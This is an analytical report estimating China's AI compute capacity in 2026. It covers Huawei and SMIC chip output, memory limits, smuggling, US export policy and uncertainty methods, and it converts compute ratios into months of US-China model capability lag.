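Cunningham estimates Nvidia's advantage in pretraining at eight to ten times. This is probably too high, at least for typical Nvidia clusters. In the same analysis, 50,000 GB300s could theoretically train Kimi K3 in five days, while 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days. To finish in five days, each GB300 would have to perform 1,100 trillion useful operations per second, almost three times the rate in the Beam run. If the GB300s only matched Beam's rate, their advantage would fall below four times. Beam is a single run and may have been poorly tuned, so the true ratio could be anywhere between these two estimates.

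Liang also reportedly put DeepSeek's total computing power at about 20,000 H100s (Digital Citizen, *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*). That is plausible, because an inventory that Tom's Hardware published in 2025 listed 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, which come to about 24,500 H100e. DeepSeek would need 500 days for the example run at the start of this section if it used all 20,000 H100s.

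A later estimate of DeepSeek's needs shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports a calculation by mainland Chinese media that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 30,000 H100s or, apparently, the same number of Ascend 950s, even though a 950 has only half the rated speed of an H100. The calculation also doesn't give the length of the training run, without which the chip count can't be checked.

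### Who uses the compute, and for what

No single developer has all of a country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these later estimates for each of the five:

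| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' compute adds up to 6.1 million H100e. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38 percent. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and their share was 51 percent, so the claim that they used less than half depends on how quickly chips are installed.

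The rest of the compute serves other customers and other kinds of AI. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and as of mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements. But the laboratories' share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year since 2023, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025.

Within a laboratory, serving users competes with research for compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Developers have to test designs and data on smaller models before they commit to a large run. Cunningham suggests the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model.

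These shares determine t in the formula for a country's training capacity. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and a fifth of that goes to final runs, t is 50 percent when "training" means all research and 10 percent when it means final runs alone. If all five developers split their compute this way and 16 million H100e are running, their research uses about 19 percent of the world's compute, and their final runs alone use about 4 percent. These percentages are rough because only OpenAI's split has much evidence behind it.

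A laboratory can still concentrate a lot of hardware on one model. The 100-day example run would use 10 million H100e-days, only 1.6 percent of what OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year.

A Chinese developer has far fewer chips to spare. Cunningham estimates that developing a model on the scale of Kimi K3 mostly on domestic hardware would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Huawei's expected 2026 output of 950DTs would be enough for at least three such projects, but many of those chips will go to inference and to companies that don't train frontier models. Chips from other Chinese designers, such as the estimated 142,000 accelerators Cambricon shipped in 2025, can't easily be added to the same run because they use different software, networks and number formats. They are more useful for experiments and inference, which would free Ascends for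 the main run. Unless the government pools the country's chips in one project, the largest run in China will depend on the chips one company can assemble.

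## A full estimate and how far its assumptions move it

The table below applies the whole formula to China at the end of 2026. It is an illustration, because many of the low and high values are judgments about how wrong the central values could be. Accelerators and computing power are in millions from the fourth row on, except in the last row.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers SMIC starts each month | 20,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |
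| Share of wafers for Huawei's accelerators | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Accelerators' worth of working dies per wafer | 10 | 14.5 | 22 |
| Accelerators the dies allow, after 20% packaging losses | 0.48 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Accelerators the memory allows | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Huawei's output (the smaller of the two) | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Huawei's output (H100e) | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
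| Other Chinese designers' output (H100e) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Installed in China at the start of 2026 (H100e) | 1.15 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Imported or smuggled in 2026 (H100e) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Retired in 2026 (H100e) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total inside China (H100e) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Rented abroad (H100e) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Total China can use (H100e) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Share for training and research | 10% | 20% | 40% |
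| Utilization, as a share of the 8-bit rating | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| **Effective training capacity (H100e)** | **22,000** | **170,000** | **1.1 million** |

The wafer shares of 25 and 50 percent come from Chris McGuire, a former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Having 25 percent more defects than in the phone-chip example would cut each wafer's output to about 10 accelerators, while using the yield model that assumes the most clustering of defects would raise it to 22.

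The central figure for how many accelerators the memory supply can support is Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The low figure excludes every accelerator that depends on Chinese or smuggled HBM. The high figure doubles both CXMT's yield and the amount of HBM smuggled in 2026, and raises Huawei's share of the foreign stockpile from 80 to 90 percent. The 910C's low rating of 0.47 H100e comes from comparing it with an H100 doing 8-bit work.

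There is little evidence on the smaller Chinese designers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, each with 80 percent of an A100's performance, which would add about 76,000 H100e. The stock at the start of the year comes from ChinaTalk's count of legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese chips.

The figure for 2026 imports assumes that smuggling continues at ChinaTalk's estimated rate for 2025, about 312,000 H100e. A million graphics cards add 150,000, if each is as powerful as an H20, and Nvidia's H200s add another 50,000. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million graphics cards. The high column assumes that all the cards they ordered arrive.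 Chips are scarce in mainland China, where an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $900,000 by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. That scarcity makes the highest import figures less likely.

The central training share is close to two rough benchmarks. Research at the five largest AI developers uses about 19 percent of the world's compute, and ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis assigns 23 percent of China's minimum hardware needs to training. The utilization figures look low because they are shares of the 8-bit rating, not the 16-bit one.

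The table leaves out any limits from packaging lines or electricity. Electricity could become a limit in the high column, where the total computing capacity inside China would need about 17 GW, including cooling at Horinger's efficiency. That is roughly 70 percent of the power capacity of the country's working data centres.

An effective capacity of 170,000 H100e could do about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. That is 21 times the example run of 100,000 H100e for 100 days, but many competing companies share the capacity and use much of it for experiments. Average capacity over 2026 is also about a sixth lower than the year-end figure, because chips arrive throughout the year.

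### How errors combine

McGuire's estimates of Chinese production show how quickly errors grow when uncertain factors are multiplied. The generous case assumes that 30 percent of dies work, 75 percent of packages work and half of the wafers go to AI chips. The harsher case assumes 10, 50 and 25 percent. No assumption changes by more than a factor of three, but together the changes cut the estimated number of accelerators by a factor of nine.

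It is unlikely that every factor is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the usual way to allow for this is to work in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose the true value of each factor is probably within $k_i$ times the central value in either direction. The product is then probably within K times its central value, where

$$\ln K=\sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2+(\ln k_2)^2+\dots+(\ln k_n)^2}$$

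Multiplying five factors, each uncertain by 1.5 times, gives an estimate uncertain by about 2.5 times if their errors are independent. If all five were too high or too low together, the uncertainty would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 times. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 4.8 times.

The same reasoning narrows the range in the table, where the high result is nearly 50 times the low one. If each low and high value marks a 90 percent range and the errors are independent, China can use about 3.6 to 5.6 million H100e of computing power, and its effective training capacity is roughly 60,000 to 430,000. The high end for training capacity is still about seven times the low end, nearly all because of uncertainty in the training share and utilization.

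Some of the errors are correlated, so the true range is wider than that. If investigators catch a smaller share of smugglers than analysts assume, the estimates of both the smuggled stock and the smuggling in 2026 are too low. If the 910C's rating is too high, so is the estimated capacity of the chips Huawei made in 2026 and in earlier years.

When the scarcest input limits output, using the central value of each input can overstate average output. Suppose dies and memory are each equally likely to support one million or two million accelerators, independently of each other. Each averages 1.5 million, but output reaches two million only if both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, so average output is 1.25 million. With a third such input, it would be 1.125 million.

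In the table, the central estimate of die supply is well above that of memory supply, but die supply is also much more uncertain. If we treat the values as 90 percent ranges, there is about a one in four chance that dies would run out before memory. The real risk is probably smaller, because Huawei could make fewer phone processors if it ran short of accelerator dies.

### Monte Carlo simulation

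Analysts usually do these calculations with a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the formula, records the answer and repeats this many times. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its smuggling estimate. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results.

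A simulation can handle lopsided ranges and rules such as "take the smaller of dies and memory", which are awkward to work out by hand. It can also handle correlation, for example by drawing the detection rate for smuggling once in each run and using it for both the old stock and the new arrivals. More draws make the answer more stable but don't improve the distributions, which for smuggling and rentals are mostly informed guesses.

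### Which assumptions matter most

An analyst can rank the assumptions by changing one at a time and leaving the rest at their central values. The policy row ranges from a loss of all rented capacity to the sale of three million H200s, an amount CFR considered in December 2025.

| Assumption | Low to high | Effective capacity (H100e) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for training and research | 10% to 40% | 86,000 to 342,000 | 4.0 |
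| Utilization | 10% to 35% | 86,000 to 300,000 | 3.5 |
| Export policy | No rentals to 3 million H200s | 131,000 to 291,000 | 2.2 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e | 155,000 to 203,000 | 1.3 |
| Chips smuggled before 2026 | 0.19 to 1.35 million H100e | 161,000 to 207,000 | 1.3 |
| Imports and smuggling in 2026 | 0.3 to 1.2 million H100e | 163,000 to 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Memory for Huawei | 1.0 to 1.95 million accelerators | 160,000 to 182,000 | 1.1 |
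| SMIC's advanced wafer starts | 20,000 to 60,000 a month | 159,000 to 171,000 | 1.1 |

Tripling SMIC's wafers has almost no effect because memory limits production for most of that range. Factories have a small effect overall because Huawei's 2026 output is only a fifth of the computing power China can use. They will matter more in later years if production grows and imports don't.

The rental range in the table may be too narrow. King's upper bound of 9 million H100e would raise effective capacity to about 490,000, more than any other single change. However, King doubts the true rental figure is anywhere near 9 million.

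The ranking is different for a comparison with the United States. Export policy has the largest effect of anything in the table if the two countries have similar training shares and utilization.

### Why published forecasts differ

CFR's analysis, which McGuire also wrote, assumes in its generous case that Huawei makes 800,000 accelerators in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 5, 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's in those years. The share falls even as Huawei's production grows fivefold, because McGuire expects Nvidia to make more chips each year and switch to much faster ones. The median case halves Huawei's numbers, and Huawei's share falls from under 3 percent to 1 percent.

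Percentages make the forecasts for 2026 look closer together than they are. The H100e figures below for CFR and the Institute for Progress (IFP) are conversions from their own numbers. IFP's numbers come from its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei (million H100e) | Nvidia (million H100e) | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, median case | 0.66 | 33 | 2% |
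| CFR, generous case | 1.3 | 33 | 4% |
| IFP | 0.24 to 0.61 | 16 | 1% to 4% |
| Epoch AI | 0.88 | 23 | just under 4% |

Epoch AI's central estimate gives nearly the same share as CFR's generous case. CFR's forecast of the computing power produced is about 50 percent higher than Epoch AI's for Huawei and about 40 percent higher for Nvidia, so the differences nearly cancel. IFP expected much less from both companies.

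The forecasts also count different things. IFP and CFR use Total Processing Performance, which rates Blackwell chips higher because of their 4-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI measures most chips by their 8-bit performance. CFR counts only Huawei and Nvidia chips, and points out that including Google's would add proportionally more to the American total than including Cambricon's would to the Chinese total. CFR estimates that Google's chips equalled 34 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, while 300,000 Cambricon chips would equal 12 percent of Huawei's.

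How the estimate treats foreign parts matters more than any of these choices. Epoch AI's roughly 26-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei is the right measure of what Huawei adds to China's supply in 2026, not the nearly 200-fold gap for Chinese HBM alone.

### Export policy

IFP's best-known figure, an American advantage of 31 times, compares the computing power that the United States and China would acquire from chips made in 2026. IFP expressed it in B300-equivalents, each worth about 3.8 H100s in Total Processing Performance. It expected American companies to design 6.89 million B300-equivalents, of which 75 percent would go to the United States, and Chinese companies to produce 167,000. IFP's scenarios can be written as

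$$\text{Elastic supply: }\frac{0.75P}{H+xP}\qquad\text{Inelastic supply: }\frac{0.75(1-x)P}{H+xP}$$

P is the planned American output, H is China's own output, and x is the share of P that China buys or smuggles. If supply is elastic, chipmakers produce extra chips for China, but if it is inelastic, each chip China buys or smuggles leaves one fewer for other customers.

IFP's sales scenarios centre on the B30A, a proposed version of the B300 with half its performance at about half its price.

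| IFP scenario for 2026 | American advantage, elastic supply | American advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all American designers' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1 times) |

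China's own output is so small next to American production that a little trade has a large effect. Doubling Chinese production would reduce the 31-fold American advantage to about 15, while smuggling 4 percent of American chips into China would reduce it more, to 11.7. If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's output, doubling its own production would change the ratio only from 4.0 to 3.5.

The most extreme scenario is hard to believe because it would require Google and Amazon, which mostly rent their chips out, to sell to China on a large scale or build data centres there. The amount in the smuggling scenario also looks too high. IFP estimated that China had smuggled about 4 percent of American output in 2024 and assumed the same share for 2026, which would be about a million H100e. If China instead smuggled 312,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, the advantage would be about 21.

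Other inputs have changed since IFP published its estimate. Replacing its figure for Chinese production with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, plus another 50% for other designers, cuts the advantage from 31-fold to 15-fold. Also using Epoch AI's higher figure for Nvidia raises it to about 21-fold.

CFR similarly argued that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide 3.4 times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026. IFP's analysis of H200 exports found that unrestricted sales would leave the United States with a 1.2- to 6.7-fold advantage in new compute, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers used 4-bit arithmetic.

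Despite American permission, sales fell far short of that scale. The January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold for US use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Beijing turned out to be the tighter limit, with about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November, awaiting approval to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October and then stopped shipping them, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. At $40,000 each, that revenue would cover about 60,000 H200s, so most of the chips in Hong Kong must have come from earlier sales or other channels.

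If Beijing let those 600,000 chips into the mainland, they would raise China's effective capacity in the central estimate by 14 percent. Using the high figure for Huawei's memory instead would raise it by 6 percent.

### Ratios that are easy to confuse

IFP's report on Blackwell chips cites a fivefold American advantage in existing AI supercomputers and forecasts a 31-fold advantage in chips made in 2026. The two figures are compatible because the first compares existing stocks and the second compares one year's new chips.

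| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Computing power produced in 2026, Nvidia to Huawei | about 26 |
| Computing power acquired from chips made in 2026, United States to China, with no exports or smuggling | 31 |
| Stock owned at the end of 2025, five American companies to all Chinese companies | about 14 |
| Computing power added since 2022, by location, United States to China | about 7 |
| Stock available for use in early 2026, rest of the world to China | about 6 |

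The last ratio comes from ChinaTalk's estimate that China could use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100e. It is the lowest because the figure for China includes smuggled chips and foreign rentals. The ownership ratio of 14 comes from Epoch AI's data, which exclude both.

These ratios can change quickly. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, combined with IFP's estimate of Nvidia's market share, implies that American designers would sell about 37 million H100e in 2026. The world's stock would then nearly triple to about 58 million. China's 4.3 million would be 7 percent of that, down from 14 percent, and the last ratio in the table would double to about 12.

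The ratio between leading laboratories can differ from the ratio between national stocks. At the end of 2025, the five largest American AI developers used about 6.1 million H100e. If that was 16 times what the leading Chinese laboratories used, the Chinese laboratories used about 380,000 H100e, or 14 percent of China's total. A ratio of 16 between laboratories is compatible with a ratio of 6 between stocks if the top American developers control a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese laboratories do of China's. The ratio between laboratories could also grow faster, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing faster than the world's stock.

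Measuring compute by electricity makes China's share look larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts it at about 11 percent in gigawatts, twice its share in H100e. Much of the hardware Chinese companies own does little arithmetic for the power it uses. An eight-chip H20 server draws about 4.2 kW and provides only 1.2 H100e, so it uses nearly three times as much power per H100e as an H200 server.

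### How past forecasts turned out

Huawei doesn't publish its production, so the only way to check an old forecast is against later estimates. Most forecasts of chip numbers have been too low compared with those estimates. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Patel and colleagues later estimated that shipments of all Ascend chips that year were 507,000.

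The forecasts for 2025 were further apart. That June, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. CFR's generous case also assumed 800,000, which CFR described as double the highest public estimate. CFR had said that SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000, but SemiAnalysis published Patel and colleagues' much higher figure. CFR may have meant their estimate of how many 910Cs China could make in 2026 with its own HBM.

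The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was far too low as a forecast of how many accelerators Huawei would add to China's supply, but the department was not necessarily wrong by a factor of four. If it was counting only chips that China could make without foreign dies or memory, the true number could have been 200,000 or lower, because Huawei had enough dies from TSMC to cover all its shipments that year.

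Forecasts for 2026 have followed the same pattern. McGuire cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, double its 2025 output, to support the Commerce Department's figure. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, and its estimate of Huawei's computing power is about 45 percent above the top of the range IFP gave in 2025. The main reason is the 950PR, without which Huawei's total would fall within IFP's range. The earlier forecasters were right that HBM would be scarce but did not anticipate that Huawei would design a chip to avoid it.

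These errors in chip counts have changed the comparison with Nvidia less than one might expect. Huawei's actual 2025 output was close to CFR's generous case, in which Huawei produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. CFR calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

Forecasts of government policy have done worse. In late 2025, CFR called China's refusal to import some American chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected the restrictions to be short-lived or narrower if Beijing cared about falling further behind. A year later, China was still blocking most H200s. The AI Futures Project estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and expected that share to hold roughly steady through 2027. If China's share has instead fallen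 to about 7 percent by the end of 2026, much of the reason is that neither the American nor the Chinese government let China buy many of the chips that American companies were selling elsewhere.

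## How many months of lead a compute advantage buys

A chip shortage matters at the frontier because it delays a country's models. Analysts usually express this delay as a capability lag, the number of months a follower takes to match the capabilities of the leader's earlier models. Converting a compute ratio into a lag also requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving.

### Effective compute and the lag formula

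The number of operations in a training run, F in the earlier formula, leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute includes them:

$$F_{\text{eff}}=\alpha\,F$$

Here α is the efficiency of algorithms and data relative to some starting date. If developers can now get last year's results with a third of the operations, α has tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ operations today gets the same results as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ did last year.

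Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower always has 1/R as much. The leader passed the follower's present level L months ago, where

$$g^{L/12}=R\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=12\times\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, IFP concludes from past trends that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. A 16-fold advantage equals 13 months of progress if effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year. If physical compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has since 2023, better algorithms and data must account for the remaining factor of about 3.2.

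| Compute ratio | Lag at 5-fold growth (months) | Lag at 13-fold growth (months) | Lag at 30-fold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 16 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| 64 | 31 | 19.5 | 15 |

Each row of the table has four times the ratio of the row above, but the lag grows by the same number of months each time. An analyst who overestimates China's compute by a factor of two is therefore off by only about three months at 13-fold growth. The growth rate matters more, since raising it from 5-fold to 30-fold cuts the lag at a ratio of 16 from 21 months to 10.

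The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, that growth is steady and the ratio constant, and that equal effective compute produces equal capability. Real models fit the last assumption only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower, at 147 against 150, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which happens to match IFP's ratio between laboratories. It labels the compute figures for both American models speculative.

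### How fast algorithms improve

An algorithmic gain of 3.2 times a year is low compared with some recent estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, estimates how fast developers can cut the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. The author fitted a trend in training compute for each score level on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The weighted average of these trends is a 60-fold improvement a year, so the compute needed halves every two months. The median trend is 16-fold, and the author expected about 20-fold over the following year.

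A few unusually inefficient models could have inflated the 60-fold figure. The author replied that score levels without those models still showed 16- to 26-fold improvements a year. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* found such rates reasonable for the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high for catch-up progress in general. The reader also thought the alternative 3-fold estimate was too low, because estimates based on pretraining leave out distillation and post-training.

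The predicted lag depends heavily on which of these rates is used. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a lag of 13 months. If the compute a follower needs to reach an old capability instead falls 20-fold a year, the lag is just under 8 months. This is closer to what analysts measure, but it doesn't explain why measured lags are shorter than 13 months, because the 20-fold rate already includes whatever later developers gain by copying earlier ones.

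Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also reports recent evidence that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, as one example of an innovation that helps more as training compute grows.

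Scale dependence would lengthen the lead. If efficiency doubled with every tenfold increase in training compute, a developer with 16 times as much physical compute would have about 37 times as much effective compute. At 13-fold annual growth, its lead would be 17 months instead of 13. The doubling is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real effect well enough to use it in a forecast. Scale dependence also makes α harder to define, because a laboratory with little compute can copy a method and still get less from it than the laboratory that invented it.

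### How analysts measure the lag

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two kinds of gap between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so estimating it requires a forecast. Published lags are usually backward-looking.

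Epoch AI calculates the backward-looking gap for every day since 2023. It takes the ECI score of the best Chinese model on that day and finds the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model is released. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145. The best American model had scored about the same in the spring, before OpenAI's o3 raised the top score to 147, so the gap was about four months. No Chinese model passed o3 in the rest of the year, and by mid-December the gap had grown to about eight months.

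Most other analysts compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The UK's AI Security Institute made such a comparison, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Chinese models partly on benchmarks it keeps private. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long human experts need for them. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores.

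| Measure | Comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models | 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 |
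| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 |

The institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so its figures suggest that Chinese models were catching up. Mozilla's figures suggest the same. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy for open models.

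### Why the measurements differ

The choice of test accounts for much of the disagreement. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can train on questions similar to those in a public test, perhaps without meaning to. CAISI's estimate of eight months fits this pattern, since its benchmarks include a private one for software work. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, finds that the choice of benchmarks greatly affects CAISI's overall result, while the gap on Epoch AI's index has stayed between about three and seven months since early 2025.

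Interconnects criticizes both measures for testing every model with the same simple software, even though developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. A standard setup makes the scores comparable but may not show what each model can do in practice.

Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI's estimated lag for cybersecurity is longer than its general estimate for 2026, and in its *Open-weight models* the lag on a test of furniture assembly from photographs is about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* instead records when the first closed model and the first open model pass a given score. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 passed one such threshold 4.3 months apart. The first model to pass a threshold often does so with some luck, so if a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, this method will tend to overstate the closed models' lead.

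A model can match a closed model released only a few months earlier and still score far below the best one available. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but yaroslavvb notes that it was nine points below the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading Chinese model in late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, so new tests may account for some of the wider gap.

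All of these measures date models by their public release. American laboratories often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and there is some evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead. Private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, so the true lead in mid-2026 was likely closer to CAISI's eight months than to four. It was longer still if ChinaTalk is right about unreleased models.

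### What a follower gains by being behind

Most of these lags are well short of 13 months. If a follower gets k times as much from its compute as the leader does, the formula becomes

$$L=12\times\frac{\ln (R/k)}{\ln g}$$

At a ratio of 16 and 13-fold growth, a lag of eight months requires a k of about 3, and a lag of four months requires about 7. The required k also depends on the growth rate. At 30-fold growth, the compute gap predicts a lag of only 10 months, which leaves much less to explain.

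ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Epoch AI asks whether each possible advantage helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot, because an advantage that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Epoch AI uses tenfold because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

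Inventing better algorithms fails this test. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest laboratories can also pay for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of chips pushes developers to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced well-known efficiency methods. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories are probably slightly more efficient out of necessity, but they publish many of their methods, so American developers can adopt them.

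Copying other laboratories' methods helps more, because a follower can skip experiments the leader has already run. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. A follower that could skip everything else would need a tenth of the compute, which is worth about 11 months at 13-fold annual growth. Real followers save far less, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

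Copying can be fast even when little information is public. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But a follower that learns a new method still has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the leader can also copy the follower. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods come close to offsetting a tenfold compute gap.

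Followers can also buy data for less by waiting. American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products more widely a few months later, for far less. Epoch AI did not assess this saving, but it would pass the test, since only a follower can wait for the price to fall. Nobody has estimated how many months it saves.

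### How much distillation is worth

Distillation is now often used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks it gives followers their largest advantage, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from except its own. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning and related techniques now use more than half of American laboratories' compute, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful solutions this work produces without spending compute on all the failed attempts.

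The best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared these models with ones trained without distillation. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and a hundredfold or more on MATH, a mathematics test. The gains were much smaller for the smallest models. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

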